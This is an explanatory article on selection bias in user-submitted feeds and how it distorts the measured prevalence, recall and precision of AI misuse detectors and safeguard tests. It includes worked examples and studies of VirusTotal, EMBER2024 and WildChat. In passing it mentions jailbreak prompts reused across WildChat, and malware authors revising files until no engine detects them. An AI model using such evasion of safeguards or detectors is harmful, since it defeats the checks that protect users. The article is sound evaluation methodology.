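# Selection bias in user-submitted data and the representativeness of AI misuse evaluation sets

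## What user-submitted feeds are and why they can mislead

A user-submitted feed is a collection of items that people chose to send in, such as suspicious files, videos that might be fake, reports of harm involving an AI system, or conversations with a chatbot. Researchers and companies use these feeds to build misuse evaluation sets, which are labelled items or prompts for testing a misuse detector or a model's safeguards. The feeds can mislead because of selection bias, the error that arises when the items in a collection differ systematically from the items it is supposed to represent. People send in what worries them rather than a random sample, so the feeds leave out anything that nobody noticed.

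File scanners come from ordinary computer security. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, which inspects it with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services (VirusTotal, *How it works*). Deepfake checkers take media that a user suspects an AI system made or altered. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) built a test set from media that users had flagged in this way. Incident databases collect reports of harm, which the AI Incident Database accepts from anyone. Volunteered chat logs come from users who agree to publication. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered users free access to a chatbot in return for their transcripts.

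User-submitted feeds are attractive because misuse is rare. If 2% of items are misuse, a team that wants 2,000 examples has to label about 100,000 randomly chosen items to find them. Users who submit whatever looks wrong do much of that searching for the team, but the team then has no direct knowledge of how the submitted items relate to everything that wasn't submitted. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes at least three things: how readily people report, how widely the systems are used, and how often each use does harm. A count that doubles in a year could reflect a doubling of any one of them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that incident records typically reflect "reporting behaviour more than occurrence".

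Another reason to doubt these feeds is that people who deliberately misuse AI try to stay hidden. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) warn in *The PPOu Framework* that an analysis of known cases will be biased if the undetected cases differ systematically from the detected ones.

### Detector sets and safeguard sets

Some misuse evaluation sets hold items such as posts, files or videos, and the tester counts which ones a detector flags. A recent set of this kind is ModerationBench, from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). Its builders took posts from the social network Bluesky and kept four groups apart:

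- 1,000 posts drawn uniformly at random from everything on the platform;
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled;
- the 1,000 unmoderated posts most similar to those, as likely misses;
- 1,000 posts from verified organisations, where harmful content should be rare.

Only the random group keeps the natural mix of harmful and harmless posts. The other groups are for narrower questions, such as whether a new detector finds posts the existing one missed.

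Other sets hold prompts. The tester sends each prompt to a model, or to a whole product with its filters, and records whether it is blocked, refused or answered. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) uses a set of 1,250 single-turn English conversations covering sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Its builders did not sample the prompts from real traffic, and they deliberately added harmful cases, so they describe the resulting rates as "not estimates of production prevalence".

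The same study shows how much the harm rate depends on the denominator. It measures the harmful responses that users see both as a share of all incoming turns and as a share of the responses shown. If a system blocks 50 of 100 turns and 5 of the remaining 50 answers are harmful, the first measure is 5% and the second is 10%.

The definitions below use the vocabulary of detectors. For a prompt set, "flagged" becomes "blocked or refused", and the arithmetic stays the same.

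### Population, label and rates

The *target population* is all the items the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, for instance every post on a platform in a given month. Evaluators often call their set "representative" without naming this population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found that writers use "representative" in several senses. In one, the sample is a miniature of the population, with each kind of item in the same proportion. In another, the sample has coverage, meaning that every relevant kind of item appears, in whatever proportion. A feed with many contributors can have good coverage and still be a poor miniature. Such a feed may be enough for a developer looking for a detector's weak spots, but not for anyone who wants to predict how often the detector will be right in use.

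An item's *label* is whether it really is misuse. Nobody knows the label of an item that never reaches the feed, and people sometimes mislabel the items that do. An item's *features* are properties such as its file type, language or date, which may not be recorded. Its *submission probability* is the chance that it reaches the feed.

*Prevalence* is the share of the population that is misuse. *Recall* is the share of misuse that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of benign items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are misuse. Recall and the false positive rate each concern a single class of items. Precision involves both classes, so it depends on prevalence:

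precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

When misuse is rare, a detector's precision depends strongly on how much of the data is misuse. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items. If harmless items outnumber attacks by 100 to 1, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones, a precision of about 50%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless items, the same detector would have a precision of 99%.

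### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of a million items, half of the misuse is conspicuous, like a crude face swap, and half is subtle, like a cloned voice reading a plausible message. Users are more likely to submit the conspicuous kind, which is also easier for the detector to catch.

| Group | Items in the population | Submission probability | Items in the feed | Share the detector flags |
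|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous misuse | 10,000 | 16% | 1,600 | 95% |
| Subtle misuse | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 40% |
| Benign | 980,000 | 1% | 9,800 | 1% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1.18% | 11,800 | |

To keep selection apart from other problems, the example assumes that every label in the feed is correct and that the detector does equally well on submitted and unsubmitted items of the same group. It also ignores chance variation in the counts. An evaluator who treats the feed as if it were the population then gets these results:

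| Measure | In the population | In the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20,000 of 1,000,000 = 2% | 2,000 of 11,800 = 16.9% |
| Recall | 13,500 of 20,000 = 67.5% | 1,680 of 2,000 = 84% |
| False positive rate | 9,800 of 980,000 = 1% | 98 of 9,800 = 1% |
| Precision | 13,500 of 23,300 = 58% | 1,680 of 1,778 = 94% |

The feed overstates the prevalence of misuse because misuse as a whole has a 10% chance of being submitted, while benign items have a 1% chance. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the *selection ratio*, here 10. The odds of misuse in the feed are the odds in the population multiplied by this ratio, so they rise from 2:98 to 20:98.

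Recall is wrong for a different reason. Conspicuous cases, which are easier to detect, make up half of all misuse but four fifths of the misuse in the feed. An operator who trusted the feed would therefore expect the detector to miss 3,200 of the 20,000 misuse items, when it actually misses 6,500.

Nearly all the error in precision comes from the inflated prevalence of misuse in the feed. Even with the correct recall of 67.5%, the feed's mix of misuse and benign items would give a precision of 93%. The operator expects about 6 false alarms in every 100 flags and gets 42. The feed gives the correct false positive rate only because every benign item in the example is equally likely to be submitted.

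A bigger feed would not help. If users became twice as likely to submit items of every kind, the feed would hold 23,600 items and every percentage in the table would stay the same. Goldstein and Sastry similarly argue that adding more cases to a cyberattack database is no real solution if the cases that stay secret differ from the public ones.

Arp and colleagues found a comparable effect with real Android apps. They trained and tested two malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play and trained and tested the detectors again. Recall fell from 96% to 85% for one detector and from 88% to 73% for the other, while accuracy, the share of all apps classified correctly, fell by less than three percentage points.

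The experiment changed the training data along with the test data, so it does not isolate the effect of a biased test set. A link to play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, which suggests that the detector had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. Still, anyone with only the first set would have had no warning. Arp and colleagues judged sampling bias to be at least partly present in 90% of the 30 leading security papers they reviewed.

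### Three ways for labels to go missing

Statisticians treat an item that nobody submitted as an item with a missing label. The usual classification of missing data into three cases goes back to Donald Rubin's work in 1976, which laid the foundations of the theory. The cases differ in what the chance of submission depends on.

Labels are *missing completely at random* when submission has nothing to do with the item:

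P(submitted | features, label) = P(submitted)

A scanner that collected every hundredth file, whatever it was, would come close to this. If the feed received 1% of each group in the example, it would hold 100 conspicuous, 100 subtle and 9,800 benign items. All four measures would then be right apart from chance error, so a low submission rate does not by itself bias the feed.

Labels are *missing at random* when submission may depend on the recorded features but, among items alike in those features, does not depend on the label:

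P(submitted | features, label) = P(submitted | features)

Suppose users upload programs far more often than documents, and malware is more common among programs. The feed then contains too much malware. But if malicious programs are as likely to be uploaded as harmless ones, and the same is true of documents, someone who knows the true mix of programs and documents can correct the proportions. Survey statisticians call this kind of submission *ignorable*. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, repeat an earlier complaint that the word is badly chosen, since the analyst cannot ignore the selection. They also warn against confusing "missing at random" with "randomly missing".

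Labels are *missing not at random* when the label matters even among items alike in their recorded features. For at least some features,

P(submitted | features, misuse) ≠ P(submitted | features, benign)

This is *label-dependent* submission. Of two programs with the same type, size and source, a user uploads the one that made the computer behave oddly, and that one is more often malicious. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) represents this dependence with a single number, γ, in a logistic model of participation, which models the log-odds of taking part. Selection is ignorable only when γ is zero. It is not ignorable in the running example, which so far has no recorded features. Misuse has submission odds of 1 to 9 and benign items have odds of 1 to 99. The odds for misuse are 11 times as high, so γ is the natural logarithm of 11, or about 2.4.

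Writers have sometimes used these terms inconsistently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, note that Rubin's 1976 definition concerned only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The conditions above follow the later usage. Rubin's paper did not mention "missing completely at random".

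How hard the bias is to correct depends on which of the three cases applies, and nobody can tell from the feed which one does. Whether data are missing at random "cannot be determined empirically", according to *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021). Checking would require comparing the labels of submitted and unsubmitted items that have the same features, but the unsubmitted items have no labels, and often nobody has recorded their features either.

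The 11,800 items in the example could also have come from a population in which 16.9% of items were misuse and every item had a 1.18% chance of submission. In that case, a recall of 84% and a precision of 94% would be correct. Someone who knew the real submission probabilities could recover the true figures by inverse-probability weighting, which counts each submitted item as one divided by its submission probability, so 1,600 conspicuous items with a 16% chance of submission would stand for 10,000. But, as Chen and colleagues observe, an analyst cannot estimate those probabilities from the sample alone and needs information about the rest of the population.

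## Deciding what to measure, and which measures survive biased submission

How much an evaluator has to know about the unsubmitted items depends on the quantity being measured. Some figures are accurate even when the submissions are badly skewed. The first step is therefore to define the quantity and the population, which official requirements don't always do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the Act does not specify the metric, the standard for deciding which posts are violations, or the set of posts to test on.

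The choice of metric can change how well a filter appears to perform. Wei and colleagues applied a simple keyword filter to 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments but classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly, compared with 94% for a filter that removed nothing.

Recall also depends on which posts are counted, and the Act could mean all visible content or only content that users have reported. With the detector from the running example, a platform could truthfully report a recall of 67.5% for all visible content or 84% for reported content. The higher figure is the right one for a fact-checking service that checks only reported content, because that is its target population.

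### Items, views or users

The evaluator also has to choose what to count. The definitions so far count each item once, however many people saw it. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) instead defined total impact as the number of views of violating content multiplied by the impact of each view. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* page, the company estimates prevalence from samples of views. Pinterest also measures prevalence by exposure (see the section on audit samples).

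Counting views instead of items can change a detector's recall as much as biased submission does. Suppose people watch each subtle fake in the running example nine times as often as each conspicuous one. The detector still catches 67.5% of the misuse items, but those items account for only 45.5% of the views of misuse.

Counting users gives a different rate from counting messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Someone who sends 200 messages, one of them worrying, counts as one affected user but adds only one affected message out of 200.

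### Five aims

Evaluators use misuse sets for five main purposes:

- estimating prevalence, for instance to plan how many reviewers to hire;
- measuring a detector's error rates;
- ranking detectors or models, where the order matters more than the exact figures;
- checking calibration, which means checking that 30% of the items a detector scores at 30% really are misuse;
- discovering new kinds of misuse.

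Discovering that a kind of misuse happens requires the least from a feed of reports, because one well-documented case is enough. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) cites a report of someone who impersonated a Ferrari executive and was exposed when the target asked a question about shared knowledge. That case shows a method of attack and a defence that worked, however likely it was to be reported. It doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, and Ho and colleagues consider public incident reports insufficient for statistical evaluation because nobody can sample them systematically.

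The absence of a kind of misuse from the feed is much weaker evidence. If a population contains 50 items of some new kind and each has an independent 4% chance of submission, the feed misses all of them 13% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, it misses them all 95% of the time.

### When submission depends on the label alone

For the other four aims, the simplest form of label-dependent submission is one in which every misuse item has the same submission probability and every benign item has another. By Bayes' rule,

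recall in the feed = recall in the population × P(submitted | flagged misuse) / P(submitted | misuse)

If the label alone determines the chance of submission, the two probabilities on the right are equal and cancel, so recall in the feed is correct apart from chance error. The same argument applies to benign items, so the false positive rate is correct as well. Both rates are correct at every threshold, so the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, is also correct.

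Suppose users submitted 10% of each kind of misuse in the running example. The feed would hold 1,000 conspicuous, 1,000 subtle and 9,800 benign items. The detector would flag 950 + 400 = 1,350 of the 2,000 misuse items, or 67.5%, which is the correct rate.

Precision would still be wrong, at 93%, with 1,350 correct flags and 98 false alarms. The repair is clearest in odds:

odds that a flagged item is misuse = odds of misuse in the set × recall / false positive rate

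Biased submission has multiplied the odds of misuse by the selection ratio, 10, and changed nothing else. An evaluator who knows that the true prevalence is 2% can correct precision by putting 2% into the formula from the previous section or by dividing the odds that a flagged submission is misuse by 10. Those odds fall from 1,350:98 to 135:98, a precision of 58%. Accuracy needs the same correction, but the feed understates it, at 93.7% compared with 98.4% in the population.

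None of this gives the prevalence, which the evaluator has to get from elsewhere. They may be able to estimate it from the share of the whole population that the detector flags. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that this share rises linearly with prevalence when the error rates are fixed, and a later section uses this relationship to estimate prevalence.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) tested re-basing on a detector that scans futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements. Official records showed which detections were real. Precision averaged 95.5% over two sets of dates on which announcements were common. On dates where only 10.5% of the candidates were real, precision was 18.3%, and the formula predicted 17.7%.

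The prediction matched closely partly because it used the recall measured on those same dates. The counts imply that the detector caught 90% of Federal Reserve announcements but about 66% of the real events on the low-prevalence dates, so recall did not carry over. With the 90% figure, the formula would have predicted a precision of 23%, which is still far closer to the actual precision than 95.5%.

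When prevalence is uncertain, an evaluator can report precision over a range of plausible prevalences. If prevalence in the running example could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, precision would lie between 41% and 74%. Ho and colleagues recommend this practice, and their hypothetical deepfake defence shows how wide the range can be. The defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate calls, so its precision is 47.6% if 1 call in 100 is an attack and 0.9% if 1 in 10,000 is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors meant to predict harmful behaviour by AI models, also reports precision at a stated prevalence.

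Rankings by recall at a fixed false positive rate survive this kind of submission. Rankings by precision do too, because the detector with the higher ratio of recall to false positive rate has the higher precision at any prevalence. Rankings by accuracy may change. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. The reported figures imply that the ensemble catches about 6% more synthetic images, but its false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. The ensemble can still be more accurate on a set where half the images are synthetic. At a prevalence of 1%, the single detector's precision is 56.5% and the ensemble's is 12.8%.

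### The precedent of case-control studies

Epidemiologists deliberately collect data this way in case-control studies. They recruit a group of people who have a disease and a group who don't, then compare the two groups' histories. The recruitment plan determines the share of sick people in the study, so that share doesn't indicate how common the disease is.

Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can fit an ordinary logistic regression to case-control data as if they had followed a random group of people over time, and still get valid estimates of each risk factor's effect on the odds of disease. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*, credit J. A. Anderson with an earlier proof, in 1972, for discrete risk factors. They also note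 that researchers cannot estimate the model's constant term from case-control data alone. The constant sets the overall level of risk, so estimating it requires knowing the prevalence.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the correction for someone who has that knowledge. With τ for the prevalence in the population and ȳ for the share of cases in the sample,

corrected constant = fitted constant − ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

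In the running example, τ is 2% and ȳ is 2,000/11,800. The expression in square brackets is therefore 49 × 0.204 = 10, which is the selection ratio.

The same correction repairs calibration when submission depends on the label alone. A detector calibrated on the feed might give an item a 50% probability of misuse, or odds of 1:1. The correction changes those odds to 1:10 for the population, a probability of 9%. Without it, an operator who sends everything above 20% to a human reviewer would waste time on many such items. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) adds that the correction has to start from the prevalence in the classifier's training data, which may differ from that in the feed used for testing.

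King and Zeng wanted political scientists to select cases by label deliberately. Their data had 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in a particular year, and the two countries were at war in only 1,042 of them. A researcher who keeps all the wars and a small random sample of the rest can save up to 99% of the variable cost of data collection. But the method requires random or complete selection within each label, and people who submit suspicious files don't select them at random.

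Their warning example is a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy people from the whole US population. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the healthy group in having sought care and found the right specialist. Taking the healthy group from people who had the same test and did not have cancer would remove this mismatch, but the conclusions would then apply only to people who get tested.

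### When conspicuous misuse is likelier to be submitted

User-submitted feeds have the same problem as the hospital. In the original running example, 12.4% of the misuse that the detector flags reaches the feed, compared with 10% of all misuse, because conspicuous items are easier to detect and more likely to reach the feed. The probabilities in the recall formula therefore don't cancel, and recall measured on the feed is 67.5% × 12.4 / 10, or about 84%, when true recall is 67.5%. Recall measured on the feed is accurate only if users are as likely to submit misuse that the detector catches as misuse it misses.

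That condition can hold for one detector and fail for another, so the feed can rank detectors incorrectly. Suppose a second detector catches 80% of conspicuous misuse and 70% of subtle misuse, with the same 1% false positive rate.

| Measure | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in the population | 67.5% | 75% |
| Recall in the feed | 84% | 78% |
| Precision in the population | 58% | 60% |
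| Feed precision re-based to 2% prevalence | 63% | 61% |

The second detector is better in the population but looks worse in the feed. Re-basing removes most of the error in precision but leaves the detectors ranked in the wrong order, because it corrects the ratio of misuse to benign items but not the mix of misuse types. The ranking reverses once conspicuous items make up more than two thirds of the misuse in the set. Since the two types are equally common in the population, this happens when users are more than twice as likely to submit the conspicuous type.

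If someone had recorded which items were conspicuous, an evaluator could calculate the correct recall for each kind from the feed. An evaluator who also knew that the two kinds were equally common could average these recalls to get 67.5% and 75%. A detector with higher recall on every kind of misuse also has higher overall recall, whatever the mix.

In practice, often no detector is best on every kind of prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a guardrail already used in production with a detector that reads a language model's internal activations, at false positive rates of 3.0% and 3.7% respectively. The guardrail caught 97.4% of harmful requests, and the activation-based detector caught 64.7%. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, the activation-based detector led by 30.6 percentage points. In a set containing only these two kinds of prompt,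 it would catch more than the guardrail if jailbreaks made up more than about 52%.

False positive rates depend on the mix of benign items in the same way. People are more likely to submit a harmless video if it looks fake, and such videos may also be harder for a detector to classify. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives a three-class example in which the class of interest stays at half the population and its recall stays at 75%. A shift between the other two classes alone raises the false positive rate from 12.5% to 18.75%.

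Weng, Li and Martin (2026) report a larger change of this sort in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They set thresholds so that seven models would wrongly flag at most 5% of the safe items in one benchmark's training data. On a different benchmark, the same thresholds flagged 16% to 17% of safe items on average. The safe items differed between the benchmarks, partly because the second paired its images with written queries. Prevalence doesn't explain the increase, because about 40% of items were unsafe in both benchmarks and the false positive rate is calculated only from safe items.

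A test set selected for difficulty can still rank models correctly. OpenAI tests its models on mental health conversations chosen because they are likely to cause failures, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. On that set, an update to GPT-5 cut the failure rate from 73% to 8%, a fall of 89%. OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% for challenging conversations in real traffic. Both comparisons favoured the newer model, but the test set suggested a larger improvement.

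The table below pairs each measurement aim with the factors that submission depends on. "Repairable" means an evaluator can correct the figure using the outside information named.

| Aim | Recorded features only | The label only | The label and unrecorded traits, such as conspicuousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Repairable with the population's mix of features | Unsafe without outside evidence | Unsafe |
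| Recall, false positive rate, ROC curve | Repairable with the mix of features | Safe | Unsafe |
| Precision, accuracy | Repairable with the mix of features | Repairable with the true prevalence | Unsafe |
| Ranking | Repairable with the mix of features | Safe by recall, precision or ROC curve; by accuracy, repairable with the true prevalence | Unsafe, unless one detector is better on every kind of item |
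| Calibration | Repairable with the mix of features | Repairable with the true prevalence | Unsafe |
| Discovery | Safe for what turns up, unsafe for what doesn't | Safe for what turns up, unsafe for what doesn't | Safe for what turns up, unsafe for what doesn't |

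## How items get into a feed, and how four feeds differ from the population

The running example gives each group of items a single submission probability. In a real feed, that probability combines several steps, and any of them can favour some items over others. An item reaches a misuse evaluation set only if:

1. someone meets it;
2. that person notices something odd about it;
3. they suspect misuse;
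4. they are willing to send it in;
5. the platform accepts it;
6. a curator keeps it for the test set;
7. a labeller can decide whether it is misuse.

Each step can depend on the item's recorded features, its label, or its difficulty, meaning how hard it is to tell whether the item is misuse.

| Step | Recorded features | Label | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone meets it | Yes: language, format, size of audience | Sometimes: a scam may have a single target | Rarely |
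| They notice it | Sometimes | Yes: misuse more often does visible damage | Yes |
| They suspect misuse | Sometimes: a familiar source is reassuring | Yes | Yes |
| They are willing to send it | Yes: people hold back private documents | Yes: offenders rarely report themselves | Yes: people send what they cannot judge |
| The platform accepts it | Yes: file size, format, scope | Rarely | Rarely |
| A curator keeps it | Yes: duplicates, unwanted formats | Yes, if the curator sets quotas for each label | Yes, if the curator drops borderline items |
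| A labeller can label it | Sometimes: some items have a traceable source | Sometimes: a fake may leave traces that settle the matter | Yes |

An evaluator can correct for selection steps that depend only on recorded features, such as a limit on file size. But if even one step depends on the label, the whole selection process does too, unless another step cancels its effect.

The submission probabilities in the running example could be the product of three rates. Suppose that 80% of items of every kind reach someone who could report them. Users suspect 40% of the conspicuous misuse they see, 10% of the subtle misuse and 2.5% of the benign items, and they send in half of whatever they suspect. Multiplying the rates gives 16% for conspicuous misuse, 4% for subtle misuse and 1% for benign items. Only the rate of suspicion differs between the three kinds, so making items easier to send in would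 not reduce the bias.

Acceptance, curation and labelling happen after submission, so the people who run a feed can record and count the items they reject and label a sample of them. Nobody has a list of the items that users encountered but did not submit. To learn about those, an evaluator needs a second collection gathered another way, such as the random samples that platforms use to check user reports against measured prevalence (see the section on audit samples). The comparisons available for the four feeds below are weaker than that.

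### VirusTotal and the files on people's computers

VirusTotal receives files from security companies and malware authors as well as from worried users. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) compared the 235 million files in VirusTotal's feed for the year to December 2021 with a security company's telemetry. The company's antivirus software collects this telemetry from tens of millions of Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share data. The software looks up files whether or not the user finds them suspicious, so a file can appear in the telemetry without the user noticing it, suspecting it or choosing to send it.

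For most of the year, the researchers stored only reports on files that at least one antivirus engine had detected. In the last month they stored everything, which allows a direct comparison:

| | VirusTotal feed | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Different files seen in the month | 39.8 million | 686.5 million |
| Files detected as malicious | 14.8 million | 1.9 million |
| Malicious share | 37% | 0.3% |

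The telemetry contained 17 times as many files, yet the feed contained nearly eight times as much detected malware. The odds that a file was malicious were about 210 times as high in the feed, but this figure should not be used as the selection ratio. If the telemetry were the population from which the feed was drawn, the feed could not contain more malware than the telemetry. The two counts also define malware differently. A file counted as malicious in the feed if at least four engines detected it, and in the telemetry if the company's own engine raised an alert.

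Van Liebergen and colleagues suggest that contributors mainly submit suspicious files and hold back files they know to be harmless, which are more likely to contain private data. Privacy may also affect the mix of file types, since people may be more reluctant to upload text files and web pages than programs. Windows programs made up 66% of the feed, compared with 51% of an antivirus company's feed in an earlier study. Researchers can work out the type of nearly every file from VirusTotal's reports, so an evaluator who knew the true mix of types could correct for this part of the bias.

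The two collections also contained largely different malware. Only 1.8% of the feed's files with at least one detection appeared in the telemetry, and only 1.2% of those with at least four. Among the files in both collections, the ten malware families (groups of related programs) found on the most computers were all potentially unwanted programs, a category that includes adware. None of them was among the feed's ten largest families of Windows malware, most of which were worms and viruses.

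Much of this difference comes from what each collection counts. Some viruses and worms change their code as they spread, so one family can produce millions of different files. The largest family in the feed, Berbew, had 19.4 million files but affected fewer than 2,000 of the computers in the telemetry. A family of tools for activating Windows had 10,871 files in the overlap between the collections but was on 2 million computers. A detector that caught every Berbew file and missed every activator would do well on a test set drawn from the feed but protect few of these users.

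Many malicious files never reached VirusTotal. During the year, the company detected 11.9 million malicious files that did not appear in the feed. The researchers looked up a random million of them and found that nobody had ever submitted 89.1%. If that share holds for the rest, about 10.6 million of the files were never submitted. The company had these files' fingerprints and its software had already judged them malicious, so a lack of suspicion does not explain why they were not submitted. Van Liebergen and colleagues conclude that security companies may share only a fraction of the malware they find.

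The feed also includes files that may not belong to the population. Malware authors upload their own programs to see whether any engine detects them, then revise and resubmit them until none does. These drafts may never reach a victim's computer. If the target population is files on people's computers, such drafts should get zero weight, but nothing in the feed reliably identifies them.

The telemetry also has selection problems. It covers only one company's Windows customers who agreed to share data, and it counts any malware that the company's engine missed as harmless. The ratios of 17 and eight therefore compare two selected collections and could be quite different with another company's data. The choice of company is less likely to explain the contrast between files and computers, which is several orders of magnitude.

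These figures are for 2021 and may not fit the feed today. The number of new files reaching VirusTotal had already declined since 2019, and the researchers thought this might be because some security companies were sharing less. When a few large contributors supply much of a feed, a change in their policy can alter its bias even if the malware people encounter stays the same.

### How detection thresholds filter the feed again

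VirusTotal reports how many antivirus engines detected a file, and researchers turn that count into a label. They usually call a file malicious if the count reaches some threshold and benign if it is zero, and discard everything in between. The threshold therefore determines which files stay in the set as well as what label they get. Because the engines disagree on the discarded files, this removes files that are harder to classify.

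Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, examined this filter in AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps. A threshold of four detections removes more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine detected. The same threshold would remove only about 13% of the detected files in VirusTotal's own feed, where 47% of new files had at least one detection on their first scan and 41% had at least four.

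To see whether this changes a detector's results, Chow and colleagues rebuilt two published Android datasets with thresholds of 2, 4 and 15. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the test period. One leading detector scored 0.84 on the dataset that originally used a threshold of 15. Its score stayed about the same with a threshold of 4 and fell to 0.77 with a threshold of 2. Over the last 18 months of the test period, lowering the threshold from 15 to 2 reduced the score from 0.84 to 0.68.

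On the other dataset, the detector scored 0.46 at the original threshold of 4, 0.45 at a threshold of 2, and 0.50 at 15. Neither difference from the original was statistically significant. So a strict threshold can make a detector look better, but it doesn't always. A low threshold also lets in more harmless apps that a few engines flagged by mistake, so some of the fall on the first dataset could come from wrong labels rather than harder malware. Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2 as a compromise.

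Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) filtered submitted files in several steps to build *EMBER2024*, a public set of 3.2 million files for testing malware detectors. They started with files that VirusTotal first received between September 2023 and December 2024. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated engines detected it, and benign if none did when VirusTotal scanned it again at least 30 days after submission. After discarding files with counts in between, near-duplicates from the same week, and files larger than 100 megabytes, they drew fixed numbers each week, including 15,000 malicious and 15,000 benign files for 32-bit Windows.

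The builders call the set a "large and representative collection of recent malware". It may well cover many kinds of recent malware, but its 50% prevalence is a design choice, and its mix of file types follows what was available on VirusTotal. Removing near-duplicates makes sense for testing whether a detector can handle variety, but it also reduces the weight of any malware that spreads in many similar copies.

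Joyce and colleagues tried to restore some of the difficult cases by adding a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every engine had missed at first. However, at least five engines eventually detected each of these files. Malware that no engine ever detects would enter EMBER2024 with a benign label, and correctly flagging it would count as a false alarm. Such files exist on VirusTotal, where van Liebergen and colleagues grouped similar files and found 190,000 that no engine had detected but that closely resembled known malware.

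### WildChat and other collections of conversations

People who use a file scanner decide item by item what to submit. WildChat's users instead agreed in advance to let the researchers publish everything they typed, in exchange for free access to a chatbot. The resulting bias comes from who finds that offer attractive and what they choose to do with a chatbot that records them, rather than from suspicion about particular items.

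The share of harmful-looking messages varies widely between collections with different arrangements. Zhao and colleagues applied the same OpenAI moderation classifier to several of them and counted the user turns, meaning single messages from a user, that it flagged:

| Collection | How conversations got in | User turns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users picked individual conversations to share | 0.16% |
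| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People tried out and compared models on a public website | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users received free access in return for all their transcripts | 6.05% |

The rate in WildChat is 38 times that in ShareGPT. ShareGPT's users chose which conversations to share afterward, and few people would share one that embarrassed or incriminated them. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) suspect that WildChat has the opposite problem, because its free access may attract people with sensitive or forbidden requests. The service also didn't require an account, which would make it more attractive to such people.

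A flagged turn is not necessarily misuse. In WildChat, 88.5% of flagged user turns are flagged for sexual content, and about 0.7% of all turns have only other flags. The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a random subset of only 1,000 examples, but Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, found moderation flags on 3.65% of that collection's 1.5 million English user turns, and flags for sexual content on 2.58%. About 1.1% therefore have only other flags, a higher share than in WildChat. The comparison is rough because WildChat's figure covers all languages. Even so, an evaluator interested in violence or harassment shouldn't assume that WildChat has more of either because its overall rate is higher.

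Zeng and colleagues also show how much the rate depends on who uses a model. They measured harassment and hate in each user's first message, before the model's replies could have provoked any. The share of first messages flagged for either ranged from 0.2% to 7% across 24 models on the same website. Some models evidently attracted far more hostile users, although users may also have adapted their opening messages to the model they were testing. The researchers warn against treating their rates as typical of deployed chatbots.

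A small number of users can account for much of the apparent misuse. WildChat contains 3,903 uses of one jailbreak prompt, all from 211 users. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that writing stories was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat conversations, but requests for explanations were most common when they took one conversation per IP address. Zeng and colleagues found that 37% of the turns flagged by either of their two detection methods were exact copies of earlier ones. A safeguard that recognises one popular prompt could therefore block a large share of the attacks in such a set.

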